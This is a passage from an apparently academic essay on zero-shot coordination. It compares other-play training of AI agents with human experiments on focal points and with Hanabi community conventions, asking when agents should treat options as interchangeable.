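A shared way of breaking ties restores the proof. Treutlein and colleagues have each designer train up to 32 policies by other-play, score each policy with a fixed function that ignores labels, and keep the highest-scoring one. They prove that this is the best rule when designers share no labels. But their scoring function is a randomly initialised neural network, and the method works only because every designer uses the same random numbers. Agreeing on random numbers is a way of agreeing on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. A preference for simple policies would be less arbitrary and would select "repeat".

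In another of their games, no tie-break gives a sensible answer. The first agent has an extra task in a third round, so the two agents are no longer interchangeable. If they fail to match in the first round, they can now be sure of matching in the second if one stays and the other switches. Every policy that is best under other-play assigns these roles, yet nothing about the extra task suggests which agent should switch. Treutlein and colleagues think that a sensible agent would pull at random after failing to match, but other-play never learns to do this because random pulls score less in training.

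They conclude that designers should be free to share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random numbers, but admit that the line between the two is vague. That line seems close to the one Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics drew when they said that players need a meta-norm from outside the game. Most people already have one such meta-norm, "repeat what worked".

Private codes can survive in Hanabi in the same way. Hu and colleagues found an other-play agent that used every colour hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card. The code treats all colours alike, so averaging over colours does not discourage it, even though a human partner would have no way to guess it.

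### Which differences are arbitrary

Giving every relabelling the same weight amounts to predicting that the partner is unbiased between a policy and any relabelled version of it, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) state in *Expected Return Symmetries*. We can't determine from the equations for *T*, *R* and *O* whether this is true of a given partner.

People call a difference between options arbitrary for at least three reasons: swapping the options leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, the partner can't perceive the difference, or the partner perceives it but has no expectation about which option anyone will choose. These reasons often apply together, but not always.

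An agent should ignore a lever's position in the computer's memory because swapping two positions changes no payoff, people can't see the positions, and nobody has expectations about them.

Now suppose the partner has never been told that one lever pays 0.9. Swapping that lever with another changes the payoffs, so the swap is not a symmetry under the formal definition, and an agent trained with other-play pulls the 0.9 lever. If the partner pulls at random, that lever is the worst one to pull. The list of symmetries is too short here because it leaves out swaps between levers that look the same to the partner.

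The colours in Hanabi are easy to see, and swapping them preserves the rules. A beginner has no reason to expect a red hint to mean something different from a blue one, so treating colours alike probably does little harm with such a partner. It would do more harm with a group that had given one colour a special meaning.

The ranks are not interchangeable, and some rank hints have a meaning that follows from the rules alone. At the start of a game, for example, a player who learns that a card is a 1 knows it is playable. But the rules don't fix the meaning of every rank hint. An agent could learn to hint 4s to mean "discard your oldest card", and other-play would not prevent this, since no symmetry exchanges 4s with 3s. Even when two options differ under the rules, people may not interpret the difference as the agent does.

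Driving shows the opposite mismatch. Hu and colleagues give the choice between left and right as an example of a symmetry that agents have no good way to break. Treutlein and colleagues list the side of the road among the social norms that they leave out of their analysis. They also describe two robots on a collision course, which can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Slowing down, like option C, works whatever the other robot does, so it is a good choice for two robots from different firms with nothing else in common. But a car on a British road that slowed for every oncoming driver would be ignoring the convention of driving on the left, which all those drivers know.

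Coordination depends on what the partner expects, and the other two reasons are useful mainly as evidence about that. A partner who can't perceive a difference can't base an expectation on it. If the rules treat two options alike, any expectation has to come from somewhere else, such as culture, language or past play.

### Learning a wider set of symmetries

Muglich and colleagues instead enlarge the method's set of symmetries, because agents form incompatible codes even in games where no relabelling preserves the rules.

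In their example, Alice sees a pet that is either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points if the pet is a cat and 11 if it is a dog, and a wrong guess loses 10. Alice can turn a light on, which scores 0.01, or leave it off, which scores nothing. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and score 0.5.

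The best plan in self-play is to use the light as a code, and "on for dog" and "on for cat" do equally well. If the pets are equally likely, either code earns about 10.5 on average. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, they lose about 10. The game has no formal symmetries, because the dog is worth more than the cat. Other-play therefore has nothing to average over and reduces to self-play.

Muglich and colleagues call a relabelling of actions and observations an expected return symmetry if it turns every best policy into another best policy, even if it changes the transitions, the observations or the reward for a single action. Exchanging the two codes is such a symmetry, so other-play that uses these symmetries averages over the codes. Using the light is then worth about 0.25 and removing the barrier, which can't be misread, is worth 5.5, so the agents remove the barrier.

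The set of relabellings must be neither too small nor too large. If it contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, other-play is the same as self-play. If it contains every possible rearrangement of policies, the training partner is effectively random, and the agent learns to cope with meaningless play. Muglich and colleagues want the set to cover the conventions a competent partner might hold and exclude those of incompetent partners.

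They learn the set from experience. In Hanabi, each designer does the following independently:

1. The designer trains six agents by self-play and then freezes them.
2. The designer picks two of the game's 20 actions to exchange, and trains a neural network to rewrite what the frozen agents observe so that they still score well after the exchange.
3. After repeating this for 64 of the 190 possible exchanges, the designer keeps the 11 that preserve the score best.
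4. The designer trains new agents by other-play with those 11 in place of the colour permutations.

The learned relabellings are only approximate. Agents that had played no part in the search averaged 23.3 points with the relabellings applied, compared with about 24.0 without them. Even so, agents trained with them coordinated with one another much better than agents trained on all 120 colour permutations. The relabellings don't help with the choice between repeating and switching in the two-lever game, since no relabelling of actions and observations turns one plan into the other.

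A wider set removes more preferences, including some that people may share. Muglich and colleagues ran into one version of this problem. Their definition counts only policies that try every action occasionally and better actions more often. If the policies tried all inferior actions equally often, removing the barrier and ending the game would count as interchangeable for Alice. Both are worse than using the light, but an agent indifferent between them would miss the option of removing the barrier, which lets Bob see the pet.

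Another version of the paper by Muglich and colleagues uses a simpler game in which two agents earn a point by matching on either of two actions. One action gives the point immediately and the other gives it a step later. The total is the same, so swapping the actions is an expected return symmetry, though not a symmetry in the formal sense. An agent trained on this symmetry would have no preference between the two actions. Two people who had to match might well both choose the immediate point.

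The same could be true of the pets. Turning the light on gives a slightly higher reward than leaving it off, and the dog gives a slightly higher reward than the cat, so a person might match "on" with the dog. Suppose a share *r* of people read "on" as dog, the rest read it as cat, and everyone guesses. Using the light then earns about 20.5*r* − 10, which is more than the 5.5 from removing the barrier if *r* is above about 76%. Muglich and colleagues tested their agents only with other agents, so *r* is unknown.

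The same question is harder to check in Hanabi. The 190 possible exchanges include swaps between a colour hint and a rank hint. If the search keeps one of these swaps, the agent trains to suit partners who use "these are your red cards" the way other players use "these are your 1s". It may then stop relying on the hint that beginners understand in their first game.

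## Laboratory tests of labels

Other-play assumes that a partner has no preference among options that the rules treat alike. Researchers can test this assumption on people by experiment, and Schelling's questions were an early, informal attempt. Most of his respondents to the coin puzzle said heads when trying to match somebody, but he had no comparison group who just named a side of the coin. Most of that group might have said heads too, in which case his respondents could have matched through a shared habit, without thinking about each other.

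### Picking and matching

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) added the missing comparison group. Pickers and matchers answered the same open questions, such as "name any flower" or "write down any year". Pickers could give any answer they liked, while matchers did well only if they gave the same answer as an unknown partner. Any difference between the two groups' answers is probably due to the matchers' attempt to match.

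To compare the groups, the experimenters needed a measure of how far people's answers agree. The coordination index is the chance that two people drawn at random from a group chose alike. If *m* people chose a given option and *n* people answered in all, the index is

*c* = Σ *m*(*m* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where the sum runs over the options. The 1 is subtracted because nobody can be their own partner. Suppose ten people split 6, 3 and 1 over three options. The index is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0)/(10×9) = 36/90 = 0.4. Two people choosing at random would match a third of the time, so it helps to multiply by the number of options, as Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) do in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. This gives 1.2, where 1 means no better than chance. Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails give an index of 0.75, or 1.5 when normalised. An open question such as "write down any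 positive number" has no fixed list of options, so only the plain index applies.

Geurts (2015) lists the most common answers to four of the questions as percentages, which are consistent with groups of 88 pickers and 90 matchers. The index values below use only those listed answers, so values based on all the answers would be slightly higher.

| Question | Pickers' commonest answer | Matchers' commonest answer | Index, pickers | Index, matchers |
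|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose (35%) | rose (67%) | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Any colour | blue (39%) | red (59%) | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The matchers agreed more often than the pickers on every question. With flowers, more of them chose the answer that was already the pickers' favourite. With years, the matchers settled on a favourite although the pickers had no real one. I suspect that many pickers wrote their year of birth, which a stranger can't know, and that 1990 was the current year or close to it.

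The number question bears on the dispute between cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning. Fewer than 5% of pickers wrote 1, but 40% of matchers did. A matcher who had correctly predicted what an unreflective person would write should have written 7. The matchers seem instead to have looked for a number anyone would recognise as special, and 1 is special because it comes first. The colour question is weaker evidence, since blue beat red among the pickers by only 39% to 33%, and matchers could easily have misjudged which was more popular. Later experimenters, including Bardsley and colleagues, therefore added a third task, in which people guess what a picker chose.

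These questions are also open-ended, and Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) found that people tend to apply different rules to restricted and unrestricted sets of options. A matching rate for "any colour" is therefore a poor guide to how often two people would match when choosing among five given colours, as in Hanabi.

### Payoffs that differ by ten cents

The matchers didn't care which answer they agreed on. Schelling expected labels to work even when partners prefer different answers, as long as both would rather accept the other's preferred answer than fail to match. He wrote that "beggars cannot be choosers" about the source of their signal.

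In an unpaid pilot for *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people in Chicago to imagine going to either the Sears Tower or the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. When each player would get $100 for matching at either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two of them would match 82% of the time. In another version, one player would get $101 for matching at the Sears Tower and the other would get $101 for matching at the AT&T Building, with the other payments still $100. Only about 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of matching fell to about 52%.

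The paid version replaced the buildings with the letters X and Y. Because the two players now had different interests, the experimenters counted the choices in each role separately. The chance of matching is then the share of player 1s choosing X times the share of player 2s choosing X, plus the same product for Y. Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, gives these results:

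| Payoffs if both choose X (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Pairs flipping coins would match half the time. People did worse than that in all three games with unequal payoffs, and a difference of only ten cents was enough to cause this. Crawford and colleagues conclude that even tiny differences in payoff make labels much less effective, and they question how well focal points based on labels work outside games with equal payoffs.

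When the difference was ten cents, the players failed to coordinate because most people in both roles chose the option their partner preferred, but when it was a dollar or more, most chose the option they preferred themselves.

Crawford explains the reversal with a version of cognitive hierarchy theory. It assumes that an unreflective player chooses the option that pays them more with probability *p*, a little above one half. Player 1, expecting such a partner, earns 5*p* on average from X, which player 2 prefers, and 5.10(1 − *p*) from Y. X is therefore better when *p* is above 5.10/10.10, or 0.505. If the higher payment is $6, the threshold rises to 6/11, or 0.545. When *p* is between those thresholds, a player who thinks one step ahead chooses the partner's preferred option if the payments differ by ten cents, and their own if the payments differ by a dollar. Player 2 reasons the same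 way, so two such players fail to match in both games. Players who think two steps ahead make the opposite choices. If 70% of players think one step ahead and 30% think two, the chance of matching is 42% in every unequal game, close to the observed rate.

The model fits well, but the narrow range for *p* comes from the reversal it is supposed to explain. The reversal also didn't appear in the skyscraper pilot. With equal payoffs, the model predicts everyone will choose X, but a quarter of the players did not.

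### Do labels do more than break ties?

In Crawford and colleagues' model, a label influences the unreflective player only when the payoffs are exactly equal. If labels had no other influence, Schelling's account would cover very little of ordinary life, where two people rarely value every outcome identically.

Larger payments don't seem to make people more likely to choose a salient label when their interests conflict. Parravano and Poulsen divided all the payments by ten in one condition and tripled them in another, as Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. Higher stakes led more people to choose the salient label only when their interests coincided.

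An older experiment suggests that labels can still compete with payoffs. In 1992, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt each of two players four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. Only the four aces together had any value, £10, so unless one player held all four, the players had to pool their cards. Each then named a sum, and they got what they asked for if the two demands came to £10 or less. The number of aces each player held should therefore not have affected the split. Yet 95% of players with two aces asked for £5, compared with 48% of those with one and 52% of those with three. A third of the players with one ace asked for only £2.50, a share proportional to their aces. Only 12% of players with three aces asked for the corresponding £7.50, while 24% asked for £6.

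In 2013, Isoni and three co-authors turned the choice into a division of objects. Each player has a base on one side of a grid that holds two discs worth money, and claims discs without seeing what the other claims. If both claim the same disc, neither gets anything. Otherwise, they keep what they claimed. In one version, each disc lies nearer to a different player, which suggests that each should take the nearer one. In the control version, both discs are equally far from both players. The table shows how much of the available money a pair drawn at random would collect on average.

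| Values of the two discs | Each disc nearer one player | Both discs equally far |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

Distance is only a label here, but players still used it when one disc was worth a pound more than the other. The gain from using it was statistically significant in the £8 and £3 game too, but had almost disappeared at £10 and £1. The pairs did much better here than with X and Y, perhaps because people are used to taking what is nearest to them and have no comparable habit involving the letter X.

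When payoffs are unequal, one partner earns less than the other, and the partners may also disagree about where to meet. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated these two factors with their "pizza night game". A couple choose between two pizza restaurants, and the wife enjoys pizza more than the husband does, wherever they eat. Their payoffs are unequal, but neither has a reason to prefer one restaurant. Pairs agreed less often than in games with equal payoffs but more often than in games with conflicting preferences, even when one player got 17 and the other 4. Disagreement about where to meet therefore seems to reduce agreement more than the inequality does.

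In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) reasoned that people in everyday life seldom know exactly what an outcome is worth to others, so experiments that show both players' payoffs might exaggerate the conflict. They ran the disc game with players who knew only their own values and didn't know whether their partner's preference matched theirs. These players couldn't disregard their own values, although knowing them didn't help with coordination, and they matched, if anything, less often than players who saw the whole conflict. When neither player knew what the discs were worth, the nearer disc was a more useful cue, but still less useful than when there was no conflict.

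Conflicting payoffs may change how people reason. Van Elten and Penczynski examined players' reasoning directly and found that team reasoning was more common when payoffs were equal, while reasoning by steps was more common when they conflicted. Sitzia and Zheng found that two-person groups deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only a little.

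### Making the label stand out more

Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, changed the label rather than the payoffs. Players saw a pie on a screen and earned money if they chose the same slice. The pie had 2, 3, 7 or 11 slices, one red and the others white. The experimenters expected red to stand out more as the number of white slices grew. In most games, one white slice paid different amounts from the rest, which all paid the same. Each of the 210 participants saw only one kind of pie.

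| Payoffs for matching | Chose red, 2 slices | Chose red, 11 slices | Chance of matching, 2 slices | Chance of matching, 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slice pays £10 each | 70% | 92% | 58% | 85% |
| Red £10.10 and £10, odd white slice £10 and £10.10 | 54% | 77% | 50% | 61% |
| Red £15 and £6, odd white slice £6 and £15 | 54% | 72% | 49% | 57% |
| Red £10 each, odd white slice £11 each | 4% | 27% | 93% | 59% |

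In the first three games, more slices led more people to choose red and raised the chance of matching. The tie-breaking model predicts no change, because it has people choose by payoff whenever payoffs differ, so these results are evidence against it. Across the four games with conflicts of this kind, people still chose red between 14 and 22 percentage points less often than when every slice paid the same.

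Most of the improvement came from adding a third slice. Compared with the two-slice pie, people chose red about 11 points more often with three slices, 17 with seven and 20 with eleven, and the differences among the three larger pies were not statistically significant. With two slices, red and white each appear once, but with three, red is the only colour that does. Making red unique may therefore have mattered more than making it rarer.

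Rojo Arjona and colleagues also tested games in which one outcome was fairer than the other or gave the pair more in total. In these games, adding slices mostly failed to draw more people to red. In the last game in the table, it made coordination worse. Both players preferred the £11 slice, and nearly everyone chose it when there were only two slices, but the red slice drew some players away as it became more conspicuous.

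The 11-slice pies resemble the painted levers. In the last game, ten slices pay the same, one of those ten is red, and the eleventh pays something else. A player who ignores colour can still single out the eleventh, and 73% of participants chose it when it paid both players a pound more. But when the eleventh slice paid £10 and £11 and the others paid £11 and £10, only 24% chose it, while 72% chose red. The 0.9 lever is less attractive than either version of the eleventh slice, because it pays both players less than the red lever does. Nobody in this experiment faced exactly that choice, but I expect most participants would have pulled the red lever.

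When all eleven slices pay £10, an agent trained by other-play on a list of symmetries that includes the colours would choose at random and match a participant one time in eleven. An agent that always chose red would match 92% of participants.

Rojo Arjona and colleagues ran the experiment again with 98 people who each saw all four kinds of pie. These people chose red more often in almost every game, and the number of slices made almost no difference. Even with two slices, 96% chose red when the payoffs were equal, up from 70%. They weren't told the results of earlier rounds, so they can't have learned this from success. The experimenters suggest that people discovered red as a solution on the larger pies and then used it on the smaller ones. The first-round results of the two experiments didn't differ significantly, which supports this explanation.

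### One choice, made once

The tasks in all these experiments are very simple. According to the instructions in the web appendix by Crawford and colleagues, each student was paired with a random classmate, would never learn who it was, and circled X or Y on a sheet of paper. This makes the results easy to interpret, because when two groups face the same payoffs under different labels, with no history and no chance to talk, only the labels can make them behave differently.

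In Hanabi, by contrast, a player can watch what the partner does over many turns and revise a guess about what a hint meant. Someone who writes down "1990" tells the partner nothing and has no later turn to correct a mistake. An experiment of this kind can show that people expect one another to prefer red to white, but not how they would interpret a hint about red cards.

Two of the experiments in the review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng suggest that the sequence of moves matters. In a 1993 game by Cooper and colleagues, each of two players preferred a different outcome, which gave that player 600 points and the other 200. They reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19% of cases when they moved at the same time, and in 62% when the first player moved first. The second player couldn't see that move, so moving first served as a label. In the other experiment, players of the disc game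 could see each other's claims and change their own for 90 seconds. They rarely left money unclaimed and divided it as equally as they could. The position of the discs then influenced only who got the larger share when an equal division was impossible.

Participants in these studies also knew they were playing with other people, usually students at the same university, so their choices don't show whether they would still pick red if the partner were a program.

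## Laboratory tests of the option that is unlike the rest

In most of those experiments, people settled on an option that stood out by its label, whereas the 0.9 lever stands out by its payoff. Team reasoners would pull it if the other levers were unpainted. Cognitive hierarchy theory's prediction depends on what unreflective people do.

The theory's prediction is very sensitive to how often unreflective partners pull the 0.9 lever. The lever is worth pulling if they choose it more than about 11% of the time, just above the 10% expected by chance. The theory therefore predicts that everyone who reflects will pull it if it attracts unreflective people even slightly, and that nobody who reflects will if its lower payoff puts them off. Hu and colleagues ran the lever game only with trained agents, so the evidence about people comes from similar tasks.

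### Pick, guess and coordinate

Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden gave the same sets of options to three groups. Pickers chose an option, coordinators did the same task as the earlier matchers, and guessers tried to name the option that most pickers had chosen. The guessers' answers show how often people misjudge the pickers' favourite.

The earlier example of the tray of food illustrates the comparison. The shares below are invented, and the last three rows give the predictions for coordinators.

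| | Chocolate cake | Lemon cake | Cherry cake | Bread roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickers | 35% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Guessers | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Coordinators, if all follow their own guess | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Coordinators, if 30% of them know what the rest will do | 65% | 21% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| Coordinators, if all reason as a team | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first prediction comes from the version of cognitive hierarchy theory that Bardsley and colleagues tested. In that version, players who think several steps ahead assume that everyone below them shares their own belief about the favourite. They therefore choose what they would have guessed, so coordinators should divide the same way as guessers. Crawford and colleagues assume instead that players who think two steps ahead know how the one-step players will divide. These two-step players all choose the chocolate cake,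 which gives the second prediction. Under both versions the roll stays rare, so a large rise in the share choosing it would be evidence for team reasoning.

Bardsley and colleagues ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some tasks had one option unlike the rest, and in others the payoffs differed. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. After considering participants' answers to a questionnaire, they concluded that how players reason depends on the context of the decision.

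That explanation is plausible, but it is little help in predicting a new case because it doesn't specify which contexts lead to which kind of reasoning. An agent that always chose the odd option would have coordinated much better with the participants in one experiment than with those in the other.

In the tasks with unequal payoffs, it is also unclear what a higher payoff means to somebody who isn't thinking about the game. Bardsley and colleagues suggest that unreflective players might miss the significance of payoffs altogether, or might like a larger number the way they like the name "Porsche" better than "Volkswagen". If payoffs work like names, "0.9" among nine 1s might attract people because it is different or put them off because it is smaller. The theory alone does not determine which.

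### A favourite word against a higher payoff

Payoffs can single out an option by their size as well as by their uniqueness. Bodoff (2020), in *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, pitted payoff size against labels in games with two options. Suppose two players each earn 5 if they both say "blue" and 10 if they both say "green". Blue is the more popular answer, but green pays more.

Blue is the better choice only if a player expects the partner to say it with probability above 10/15, or two thirds. A player with no idea what the partner will do should say green, so economists call green risk dominant. Green is also payoff dominant, because both players prefer matching on it. For players to choose blue, the label therefore has to outweigh both of green's advantages.

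Bodoff showed a focus group 31 pictures, asked what words came to mind, and made a pair from two of the words for each picture. Participants in the first study did not see the pictures. Each of 25 people stated the probability that they would pick each word in a pair, 37 others guessed the average of those probabilities, and 38 played the coordination games. The words appeared in a random order for each player, and the players knew this, so they couldn't coordinate by both picking the first word.

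The payoffs ranged from about 50 to 150 points and were generally lower for the words that guessers thought people were more likely to pick. If guessers thought one word was one and a half times as likely to be picked as the other, it was worth about two thirds as many points. The chance of each word multiplied by its payoff was therefore about the same, so a player who agreed with the guessers and expected an unreflective partner would have had little reason to prefer either word.

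The players chose according to the payoffs, and the popularity of the words made almost no difference. Bodoff explains this by supposing that each player expects a naive partner to take the higher payoff. Team reasoning predicts the same choice, since the best rule for the pair is for both to take the option that pays more. The experiment can't distinguish between the two theories. Bodoff deliberately used only two options, so that neither could be the odd one out and the theories would not make different predictions.

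The second study used the same pairs of words but showed players the picture from which each pair came. Players mostly chose the word that was more salient to them, even when the other word was payoff dominant and risk dominant. A model that ignored payoffs predicted their choices well. A version in which players considered payoffs when the two words were within about 13% of each other in salience predicted them somewhat better. This version has an extra adjustable parameter, so the modest improvement is weak evidence that players have such a threshold.

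Bodoff considers this result much harder to explain by team reasoning. Two players who asked what was best for the pair would ignore the picture and choose the word that paid more. One possible reply is that the picture changed what players thought the task was. Someone who sees a picture of a beach and two words may think the task is to name the picture, and may expect their partner to think so too. If so, the players were following a rule they expected their partners to follow, although a better rule was available.

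Both studies used the same words, and the picture did not change the rules. A program that used only the payoff table would behave the same way in both, doing well with the players in the first study and badly with many in the second. Bodoff added the picture because most situations that coordination games are supposed to represent give people something to respond to. Hanabi does too, since players see cards and hints when they choose their actions. If the picture's effect carries over to such situations, laboratory tasks that ask people to choose a word without any context probably understate how much labels matter.

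### What makes an option stand out to a program

Researchers in artificial intelligence tried to use focal points well before other-play. In *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (2000), Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster looked for task-independent criteria that agents could apply when they cannot communicate. They modelled the search for a focal point with decision theory, which makes it easier to account for each agent's gains. They also modelled it with step-logic, in which an agent draws its conclusions one step at a time, and which better represented how hard some solutions are to find. In simulations on randomly generated tasks, focal points seemed to be an effective heuristic.

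Their approach uses four sources of focality:

- **Uniqueness.** The option is the only one with some property.
- **The complement of uniqueness.** It is the only one without a property that all the others have.
- **Centrality.** The other options lie symmetrically around it.
- **Extremeness.** It has the most or the least of something, such as height or weight.

All four can be computed once someone has listed the relevant properties. The list is longer for a program that has information about what people notice than for one that has only the rules.

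| Source | Found from the rules and payoffs | Needs knowledge of the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The only lever that pays 0.9 | The only red lever |
| Complement | The only lever that costs nothing to pull | The only food on the tray that isn't cake |
| Centrality | The middle of three rooms that players must walk through in order | The middle square of a grid printed on paper |
| Extremeness | The lever that pays the most | The tallest object on a table |

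Matching on an extreme option is harder than matching on the middle one, because every scale has two ends. In Blume's row of three identical objects, two agents who treat the directions alike can both choose the middle object, but if both choose an end, they match only half the time. When options differ in payoff, players know which end to choose because both prefer more to less. With height, each player must already know whether the other would think of the tallest or the shortest.

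Two of Schelling's puzzles show how much the answer depends on the list of properties. *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010) describes how Schelling asked people to mark the same square on a grid. On a three-by-three grid, most people marked the centre. On a four-by-four grid, which has no central square, they tended towards the upper left, and most marks lay on the diagonal from there to the lower right.

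Every square has the same payoff, so an agent that knows only the payoffs must treat them all alike, and it matches a partner one time in nine on the smaller grid and one time in sixteen on the larger. If the designer tells it which squares are neighbours, the only remaining symmetries are the rotations and reflections of the grid. The centre of the smaller grid stays in place under all of them, so the agent marks it and agrees with most people. On the larger grid, the four corners are interchangeable, and so are the four inner squares. The agent can narrow its choice to one of these sets of four and match a similar agent a quarter of the time. To choose the upper left, it would have to know something about people, such as which way they read.

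Schelling's puzzle about dividing 100 objects into two piles works like the smaller grid. Of the 101 possible divisions, only 50 and 50 stays the same when the piles are swapped. More than three quarters of his subjects chose it, so two of them would match more than half the time. An agent would find the same answer if it knew the piles were interchangeable, but not if it saw only 101 options with equal payoffs.

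Zuckerman and colleagues point out that two agents running the same algorithm necessarily choose the same option, so they wanted a program that could make the same choice as a person. Their list of rules differs slightly from the earlier one and consists of firstness, centrality, extremeness and singularity, which includes being the only one of a kind. They described the options in these terms and trained a classifier to predict which one an arbitrary person would choose.

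In three kinds of task, all with equal payoffs, these classifiers had a correct classification rate 40% to 80% higher than classifiers trained on the raw description, which suggests that people attend to properties of this kind. They also did 35% better than focal point rules with no learning. This suggests that the rules alone leave out something important, which the classifiers could learn only from people's choices.

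They probably leave out, among other things, the order of priority among the rules. Suppose the ten levers are in a row and the third is red. Uniqueness selects both the red lever and the 0.9 lever. Extremeness of position selects the two end levers, firstness selects the leftmost, and centrality selects nothing because ten is even. A program that applied every rule correctly would still have four candidates.

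### When structure and labels point to different options

It's hard to say how often structure and labels agree in ordinary life. Experimenters choose tasks that separate the explanations they want to test, so the share of their tasks in which structure and labels conflict doesn't show how often they conflict elsewhere. In the puzzles above, structure and human habit agree on the centre of the small grid if the program knows the relevant geometry, and on the equal piles if the piles can be swapped. With heads and tails, or the larger grid, structure doesn't select a single option, but people use labels to choose one.

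In direct conflicts, people's choices depend on the size and kind of payoff difference and on what else they see. Bodoff's players chose the higher payoff when they saw only words and the more salient word when they saw a picture. When Rojo Arjona and colleagues used 11-slice pies, most people chose the odd one out if it paid both players more. Few did if its payoffs were unique only because they reversed who earned the extra pound.

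These results all support choosing the red lever over the 0.9 lever. People who go by payoffs would prefer any of the nine full-paying levers to the 0.9 lever, and could use the paint to agree on one of the nine. People who go by labels would pull the red lever. The 0.9 lever would be the natural choice only for players who ignored the paint or doubted that their partner had noticed it.

A direct test would be inexpensive. Experimenters could give one group the ten levers unpainted and another group the same levers with one painted red, and ask separate groups to pick a lever freely and to guess the most popular pick. The unpainted version would show whether people choose the 0.9 lever, and the picks and guesses would show whether they chose it by predicting an unreflective partner.

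## Conventions in the records of expert Hanabi players

Hanabi players face interchangeable options on almost every turn because the five colours differ only in name. Many play on Hanab Live, a website that keeps public logs of games.

The H-Group, a community of players that started in February 2016, plays on this site and agrees on its conventions before each game. According to H-Group's *About*, the list of conventions eventually grew long enough to need official documentation. H-Group's *Learning Path* sorts the conventions into 25 levels. Newer players tell the others which level they want to play at, and everyone plays at that level.

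### Five rules and one hand

Suppose Alice, Bob and Cathy take turns in that order. The red stack has reached 2, the other stacks are empty, and the discard pile contains no blue cards. Nobody has given Bob a hint yet. He holds these cards, which he can't see:

| | Slot 1 (newest) | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob's hand** | red 3 | green 4 | blue 1 | blue 4 | purple 5 |

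If Bob has nothing better to do, he discards his oldest unhinted card, which players call the chop. H-Group's *Level 4* gives this as the normal rule. Here the chop is the purple 5. The deck has only one, so if he discards it, the team can no longer score 25.

Alice can prevent this with a hint that means "keep". H-Group's *Save Clues* allows such hints only for a chop card that is a 5, a 2 whose other copy nobody can see, or the last remaining copy of some other card. If Alice hints 5, Bob keeps the purple 5, and slot 4 becomes his chop.

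A hint about any other card means "play". A hint that touches several cards is about only one of them, called the focus in H-Group's *Single Card Focus*. When two or more of the touched cards had no earlier hint, the focus is the chop if it is among them, and otherwise the leftmost of them. If Alice hints blue, she touches slots 3 and 4, so Bob plays the blue 1 from slot 3 and keeps the card in slot 4.

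The same hint can mean something different a moment later. Suppose Alice hints 5, Bob gives a hint himself, and Cathy then hints blue to Bob. His chop is now slot 4, so that card is the focus. The H-Group saves 5s and 2s with number hints, and nobody has discarded a blue card, so Bob concludes that slot 4 is the blue 1. He plays it, but it is the blue 4, and the team loses a life. Cathy should have hinted 1, which touches only slot 3.

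The fifth rule lets a hint point to a card that it doesn't touch. Suppose Cathy's only red card is a red 4, which isn't her chop, and Alice hints red to her. The hint means "play", but the red stack still needs a red 3. Bob infers that somebody holds the red 3. He first looks for a card that an earlier hint marked as a possible red 3. There is none, so he plays his leftmost untouched card without knowing what it is. It is the red 3, and Cathy can now tell that her card is the red 4. This move is called a finesse, and H-Group's *The Finesse* works through a similar example.

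### Renaming the colours

Swapping red and blue in every hand, on the stacks, in the deck and in the hints gives Bob blue 3, green 4, red 1, red 4 and purple 5, and puts the blue stack at 2. Without a hint, he still discards slot 5. A red hint now makes him play slot 3, and a blue hint to Cathy makes him play slot 1. The other colour permutations also leave his moves unchanged, because the five rules depend only on a card's age, its rank, the hints it has received, and whether its stack is ready for it. All five rules are therefore equivariant to colour permutations.

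None of the conventions in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* singles out a colour, though many single out a rank. Sometimes the reason lies in the deck, as with the 5s, which have only one copy in each colour. The reason for saving 2s is weaker, since the deck has as many 2s as 3s. The H-Group saves 2s because its players find them important for reaching a perfect score. Another group could save 3s as well, and treating the colours alike doesn't determine which ranks to save.

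An agent that has learned to have no preference among the colours therefore loses nothing that these players rely on, at least in the standard game. Players sometimes rank the colours in variants with special suits. *Variant Specific 2p Strategies*, a collection of players' notes on such variants for two people, includes a rule that when a number hint could refer to several cards, the player should assume yellow first, then red, then the colour of the leftmost stack. A stack's position on the screen is a label, like the paint on a lever.

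### What the symmetry leaves open

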